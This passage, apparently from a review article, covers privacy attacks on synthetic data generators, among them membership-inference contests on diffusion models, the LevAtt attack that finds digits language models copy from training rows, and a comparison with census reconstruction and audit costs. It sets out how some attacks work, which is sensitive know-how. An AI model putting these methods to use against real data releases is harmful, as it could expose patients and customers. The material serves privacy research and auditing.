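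Gen-LRA ranked first more than twice as often as any other attack, but even on the 100 files where it did best, its median AUC was only 0.594. Distance-based attacks occasionally did far better, but only on a few files that contained almost exact copies of training records. Strong leaks of this kind are rare but serious, and averaging over many files would hide them.

Ward also found that testing one table at a time underestimates the leak when a person's data are spread over several linked tables, such as a bank's lists of clients, accounts and payments. A generator may copy little in each table and still reveal which combination of records belongs to one client.

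### A contest on diffusion models

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, held a contest on tabular diffusion models from December 2024 to February 2025. It trained the models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. Contestants received a list of transactions, half of them training records, and had to say how likely each was to be one. The organizers scored them on the share of training records they caught when at most 10 percent of the others raised a false alarm, so random guessing would catch 10 percent. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, report the results from 71 participants:

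| What the attacker had | Transactions only | Transactions with linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rows | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic rows and the model | 46% | 35% |

One team won all four parts of the MIDST Challenge. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025), which describes the team's method for attacking the model directly, reports that attacks designed for image models worked poorly on tables, and that the particular noise an attacker adds makes a large difference. The team's attack adds many different samples of noise to a candidate row, measures how badly the model removes each one, and trains a classifier to recognize the pattern of errors that training records produce.

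Attackers who had only the synthetic rows used less direct methods. *MIA-EPT* (2025), which came second for linked tables with 20 percent, works from the model's output alone. But the contest gave every entrant 30 practice models whose training records they could see. A real attacker with one published file would have to train similar models on similar data, which requires knowing or guessing how the data holder made the file.

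An attack that catches 25 percent of training records while wrongly flagging 10 percent of other records shows a clear leak, but it would rarely prove anything about one person. In the contest, where half the candidates were training records, about 71 percent of the attacker's accusations would have been correct. If only one candidate in 20 had been a training record, about 12 percent of the accusations would have been correct.

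It is unclear why contestants who attacked the model directly did worse when they had the linked tables, since they could have ignored the extra information. The contest also included a second type of diffusion model, TabSyn, and the few contestants who attacked both types did better against TabDDPM. TabSyn may be safer, or researchers may just have had less practice attacking it. All the generators in the contest were diffusion models, so the evidence that these memorize more than other kinds comes from the benchmark.

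### Digits that language models copy

Large language models can also generate tables. A program writes each row as text, and the model produces new rows one piece of text at a time. The data holder can either fine-tune a small model (train it further on the private table) or put some real rows into a larger model's prompt and ask for more like them.

Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, showed that such models sometimes copy long strings of digits from real rows. Tests that treat a row as a list of quantities can miss this. Suppose a real row contains the amount 1042.77 and a synthetic row contains 9042.77. A distance test would put the rows far apart because the amounts differ by 8,000. As text, however, they differ in only one character, and two unrelated amounts would hardly ever share the other five digits in the same order.

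The LevAtt attack writes every row as text in a fixed format. It then computes the Levenshtein distance from the target's row to the nearest synthetic row, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. A low distance suggests that the model was trained on the target's row. The attacker needs the synthetic file and the target's complete record, but no reference sample or knowledge of the model.

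To test the prompting method, the researchers gave each model 32, 64 or 128 real rows from one of 35 public datasets and asked for the same number of synthetic rows. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and TabPFN-v2, a model trained specifically on tables. GPT-4o-mini leaked relatively little. The other two leaked a great deal on their worst datasets and generally also produced the most realistic files. On one dataset, with 128 rows in the prompt, LevAtt separated the rows in TabPFN-v2's prompt from other rows without error, while attacks based on numerical distance failed.

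They also attacked fine-tuned models on five datasets and found copying there. One of the methods they tested, RealTabFormer, has a training rule that keeps synthetic rows from coming too close to real ones. The rule measures closeness numerically, so it does not directly prevent the model from repeating digits.

Copied digits can reveal more than whether a record was in the training data. A six- or seven-digit bank balance or laboratory result is close to unique, so a synthetic row that repeats it contains a fact about one customer or patient. But an attacker without the original record could not tell which digits the model had copied, and LevAtt does not solve that problem.

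Ward and colleagues propose two defences. One changes some digits after the model has written them. The other makes the model choose digits more randomly as it writes, and it defeated the attack with little loss of quality. Neither gives the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does, so a different attack might still find a leak. The models in the prompting test date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may copy more or less.

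Golob and colleagues did not include language models in their benchmark. They expect fine-tuned ones to resemble TabDDPM, since both are large models trained directly on records, and they suggest running the memorization test on them first.

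## Where the census case carries over to black-box sampling and where it does not

Someone who samples a generator gets only artificial rows, whereas an attacker using the 2010 census tables had exact counts to work back from. For example, block 1001 of tract 51.03 in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents in 2010. Twelve were Black, four were White and none was Hispanic. Abowd and colleagues show that only one list of 16 records fits the block's published tables. The list has a single man aged 67 to 69, who is White, so anyone who knows his address, sex and age can learn his race and ethnicity from it.

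### The same block as training records

Suppose someone fits a generator to these 16 records, and an attacker sees only the rows it produces. What the attacker learns about the man depends on how much information from the records the generator kept.

A generator that memorized the block picks one of the 16 real records at random for each row. Annamalai and colleagues tested such a generator as the extreme case, in which sampling error is the only protection. The probability that the man appears at least once in 100 rows is 1 − (15/16)^100, or 99.8 percent. Every row for a man of his age lists the race as White.

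Another generator might keep only the totals by race and, separately, the totals by sex and age. Because it picks race without regard to sex and age, it would make a man aged 67 to 69 White 25 percent of the time, the White share of the whole block. A generator that kept race by broad age group would make him White 75 percent of the time, because three of the four residents over 65 are White.

| Release | Chance that it gives his race as White | Attacker's best estimate without his record |
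|---|---|---|
| 2010 tables | 100% | 20% |
| Generator that memorized the block | 100% | 20% |
| Generator that kept race by broad age group | 75% | 67% |
| Generator that kept separate totals | 25% | 20% |

The last column is the leave-one-out baseline. Without his record, the first two releases would show no man of his age, so the attacker would rely on the other 15 residents, three of whom are White. Including his record adds 80 points for those two releases, 8 for the generator with broad age groups, and 5 for the one with separate totals.

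### Exact counts and estimates

Because the 2010 counts were exact, an attacker could reject any list of residents that missed a single count by one person. Counts estimated from sampled rows don't allow this because they have sampling error. With 100 rows from the memorizing generator, the estimated number of men aged 67 to 69 on the block has a standard error of 0.4, so the attacker could sometimes infer two men when there was only one. With 1,000 rows, the standard error is 0.1.

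Drawing more rows doesn't remove the model's own error. In the tests by Annamalai and colleagues, the total error approached zero only for the memorizing generator and RAP.

The accuracy of a release's counts matters more than whether it consists of tables or rows. In this respect, the 2010 tables were riskier than most generators. But a million rows from RAP gave nearly exact counts and left even ordinary people exposed. The 2020 Census tables contain noisy counts, and the Bureau's attack on them did little better than guessing.

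### Proof that a row is real

The census attacker can run a second program to check whether any other list of residents fits the tables. For 97 million people, no other list fits, so the attacker knows without seeing any confidential data that the reconstructed rows for those people match the file behind the tables.

A sampled row comes with no such proof. The generator that kept only separate totals has lost the link between age and race, but it still has a 79 percent chance of producing at least one White man aged 67 to 69 in 100 rows. The attacker does better by looking at all the rows for men of that age, about six in total. If all six are White, the generator almost certainly did not pick race independently of age, since independent picks would all be White only about once in 4,000 tries. But the rows alone can't rule out that the generator learned from other blocks that men of that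 age in the area are usually White.

Synthetic records also match real people by coincidence. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with synthetic text. The researchers assigned each record to a training half or a held-out half by a coin flip, fine-tuned a language model on the training half, and searched its output for personal details that belonged to only one record, such as a phone number. On a set of financial documents with invented personal details, they found 763 matches, 271 of which were with records the model had never seen.

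The paper calls such matches phantom disclosures. They can occur because the model learned which area code is common, because it had already learned the format of phone numbers, or because its earlier training included the records. Coincidences should be about as common in the training half, so roughly 271 of the 492 matches there were probably coincidences too. Someone who took one of the 763 details in the output for a real leak would be wrong more often than not.

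This also happens with tables. In *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a synthetic file had no exact matches with its 9,000 training records but had nine with held-out records. An outsider who recognized those nine people would have wrongly concluded that the generator had copied them.

The lack of proof makes synthetic records less dangerous than the 2010 tables, unless someone else supplies the proof. ReconSyn showed that vendors do so when they publish similarity scores. An attacker can also do harm without proof, since an insurer who believes a false match may act on it.

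### Being in the file

Everyone is supposed to be in a census, so learning that a person's record is there reveals nothing, though learning which home it lists can, as the attack on overcrowded housing showed. When a generative model is trained on a clinic's patients, learning that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. The census attack provides no evidence about this risk, which is one of the main ones for synthetic medical records and is greater for the generator than for the census.

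Training on a sample also gives people some protection. The Bureau published individual records from 2010 for only a 10 percent sample, so a person who was unique in the published file might have matched several people outside it. Suppose Ruth's block had four women over 80, and only Ruth answered the county survey. A generator might then give Parkinson's to every woman over 80 on that block. An attacker who doesn't know who answered has a one in four chance of attaching the diagnosis to the right woman. The reconstructed census records included everyone, which is one reason they broke the Bureau's own rules for publishing individual records.

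This protection fails against an attacker who knows who is in the sample, as Annamalai and colleagues assume.

### How much an attacker can collect

Attackers can use more of the Bureau's published tables than its researchers did, but the set of tables is fixed. A file of synthetic records is also fixed, and is often too small to support precise estimates. If an interface generates rows on request, attackers can keep collecting more.

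The difference is largest for someone who makes up a tiny part of a large table. Suppose a generator has memorized a million records, including those of the Alabama block. An attacker would need about 6.5 million rows to have a 99.8 percent chance of seeing the man aged 67 to 69. If customers can specify the block, 100 rows are enough, and if they can also specify sex and age, one row is enough.

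But an attacker who specifies attributes can't tell from the answer whether a matching person is in the table. The block has no man aged 40 to 44, and the 2010 tables show a zero there, but a generator asked for such a man will usually make one up. The attacker can still learn more about someone already known to be in the table.

Annamalai and colleagues recommend that auditors test files larger than the one the data holder plans to publish. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that vendors' similarity tests evaluate one file at a time and so rate a hundred releases as no riskier than one, although the vendor consults the real records for each. Without differential privacy, an interface with unlimited rows can be riskier than fixed tables, but additional rows do not weaken a differential privacy guarantee.

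### Copying and smoothing

The 2010 tables exposed people because the tables were accurate. Generators can expose people in other ways. SMOTE places its rows on lines between real records, and some language models repeat digits from real rows. A generator can also smooth away unusual people, as the generator with separate totals does to the man in Alabama. Three-quarters of the men his age that it produces are Black, which hides his race but would mislead a researcher who used the file to study older White residents.

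A generator can therefore be inaccurate and still leak. Golob and colleagues compared several measures of a synthetic file's resemblance to the real table with the success of a random-forest attack. Files that resembled the table more closely were generally easier to attack, but for every measure they found pairs in which the file with less resemblance was the easier one to attack. TVAE and MST with an ε of 0.1 reproduced the distribution of values within columns almost equally well, yet the attack scored 24.1 against TVAE and 16.0 against MST. At an ε of 1,000, PrivBayes, a differentially private Bayesian network, matched those distributions as well as a second real sample would have, yet it was safer than three generators that matched them far worse.

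A data holder can't judge the privacy risk of a synthetic file from its quality, and a file with inaccurate statistics may still expose people in the training data. In that respect a generator can be worse than a table of counts. Both releases can expose unusual people the most.

### The number of attributes

The Bureau reconstructed five attributes, and only race and ethnicity were new to the attacker. Synthetic files often have dozens of columns, many of them more sensitive.

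More columns give an attacker more groups to count. When Annamalai and colleagues raised the number of counts in their attack on RAP from 1,000 to 10,000 on the fire department data, the attack's accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points. More columns also make a person's combination of known attributes more likely to be unique.

But a wide table is harder for a generator to learn. On the business survey with 130 columns, the best attack scored only about 6 points above blind guessing on average. It did better on a few columns, scoring 9 to 12 points above guessing on whether a firm offered health insurance, a retirement plan or holidays, which were predictable from the firm's industry and size. For payroll and receipts, it gained less than 2 points.

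*A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation* (2025) also provides some evidence on membership, from an attack on records produced by commercial language models. The attack did no better than guessing on tables with 5 or 10 columns and much better on wider ones. This evidence is weak because the study links the rise to less realistic rows, and an attack may succeed by spotting unrealistic rows without learning who was in the training data.

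The census attack thus inferred a few facts with near certainty, while attacks on wide synthetic files infer many facts with uncertainty, some of them more harmful. The comparison may change for very wide tables. Hospital records, genetic data and bank transactions can have thousands of columns, but Golob and colleagues tested at most 130, and several of their strongest attacks become slow as the number of columns grows.

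### What the attacker knows about the method

The Bureau's attacker needed the published tables, their documentation and a commercial solver. The reconstruction worked without the swapping rates, which the Bureau kept secret, although their secrecy left some doubt about whether a reconstructed person really lived on the block.

Many attacks on generators assume more access than a released file provides. Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, note that the simulated attacker can usually sample the generator at will and train another of the same design. Someone who downloads a file of synthetic records from a hospital may be able to do neither.

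Reconstruction depends less on knowing how the file was made. The attacks by Annamalai and colleagues and by Golob and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the data holder's method. The census attack is still more worrying on this point because it required neither the generator's design nor a list of who was in the data. Data holders should not rely on secrecy, because the attack on SMOTE estimates the method's settings from the file itself and many generators are free to download. Differential privacy does not require the method to be secret.

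### "Aggregated" and "artificial" describe a format

The Census Bureau's researchers turned tables into individual records, and an attacker can make tables from a synthetic file by counting its rows. If the conversion loses little information, the format of the release can't be what protects people's data. The Bureau overlooked this in its rules for 2010, which treated tables less strictly than individual records. A vendor makes the same mistake by calling a file anonymous because its rows are artificial.

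Two practices from the census dispute apply to either format. One is to subtract from an attacker's accuracy what they could infer without the person's record, and the other is to look at the most exposed people separately. On the Alabama block, a guess that every resident is Black is right 75 percent of the time, and reconstruction is right every time. The average gain is 25 points, but it is zero for the 12 Black residents and 100 for the four White residents.

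Golob and colleagues recommend that data holders report both the gap between training and held-out records and the scores for each group of people. A single run of the attack produces both.

### Auditing a large release

Measuring risk this way is practical for a few thousand records and very expensive for millions. The most direct method picks a target, fits many generators with and without the target's record, and trains a classifier to tell their outputs apart. To find the most exposed person, an auditor would have to do this for everyone. Hafner and Sun give the cost as

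N × (T × cost of fitting one generator + cost of training one attack)

where N is the number of records and T is the number of generators per target. The cost of fitting a generator itself rises with N, so doubling the table at least quadruples the work.

*Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) used 1,000 such generators in its attack. At 1,000 per person, auditing a million people would require fitting a billion generators, which would take about 1,900 years of computing at one minute each. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a company with billions of records publishes a new synthetic file every week.

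Auditors usually test only selected targets to save time. The TabularARGN study picked the records farthest from all the others, and *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) also favours choosing targets to limit the work. Hafner and Sun warn that this can miss people. A record may be hard for a model to fit whether or not it was in the training data, but the risk depends on how much difference its presence makes. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance which patterns the model will learn, so a person who is unusual in only one respect may go untested. The same problem appeared in the early attacks on hospital records, which exposed some outliers but not others.

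Amin and colleagues propose an audit that takes less computation because it needs only one fitted generator. If the generator has learned nothing from individual records, a detail in its output that matches only one record is equally likely to come from the training half of the data or the held-out half. In one test, they asked a language model to rewrite each training record without its personal details. For the Postings dataset, the output contained 121 details that each matched only one record, 116 from the training half and five from the held-out half.

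Allowing for chance, at 95 percent confidence, the training half's share was at least 84 percent. Differential privacy with budget ε would limit that share to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

so the rewriting process could not have satisfied an ε below about 1.6. The audit also gives the data holder a list of the details that leaked.

The audit requires the generator to train on only part of the data. Its result describes the file as a whole, so it could miss one badly exposed person. Amin and colleagues ran the audit only on text. It could in principle work on tables, with a rare combination of values in place of a phone number, but the auditor would have to decide which combinations matter.

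Another approach tests the training software by adding artificial records, known as canaries, to the training data and checking whether an attacker can detect them. Hafner and Sun describe a version that needs only two training runs and does not depend on the private data, so a developer could run it as a routine software test. It can catch errors such as adding the wrong amount of noise. Ponomareva and colleagues note that canaries quite unlike the real records often give the strongest signal but may reduce the quality of the output, so they suggest auditing a model trained with canaries and releasing another trained without them. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) objects that such tests measure the exposure of artificial records built to be memorized, and so provide little information about which real people are at risk.

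An auditor who runs only one attack may miss a leak that another would find. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025) compared attacks on nine generators and 57 datasets and found that none was consistently the best.

Even a thorough audit can only show that a release leaks at least a certain amount. Amin and colleagues also audited language models they had fine-tuned with differential privacy at an ε of 10. Their test found no sign of a leak in any of three datasets, but it had no matches in the third. An older method that uses planted records found a weak leak there, with an AUC of 0.56. By the formula above, the guarantee at that ε would have allowed up to 99.995 percent of the matches to come from the training half.
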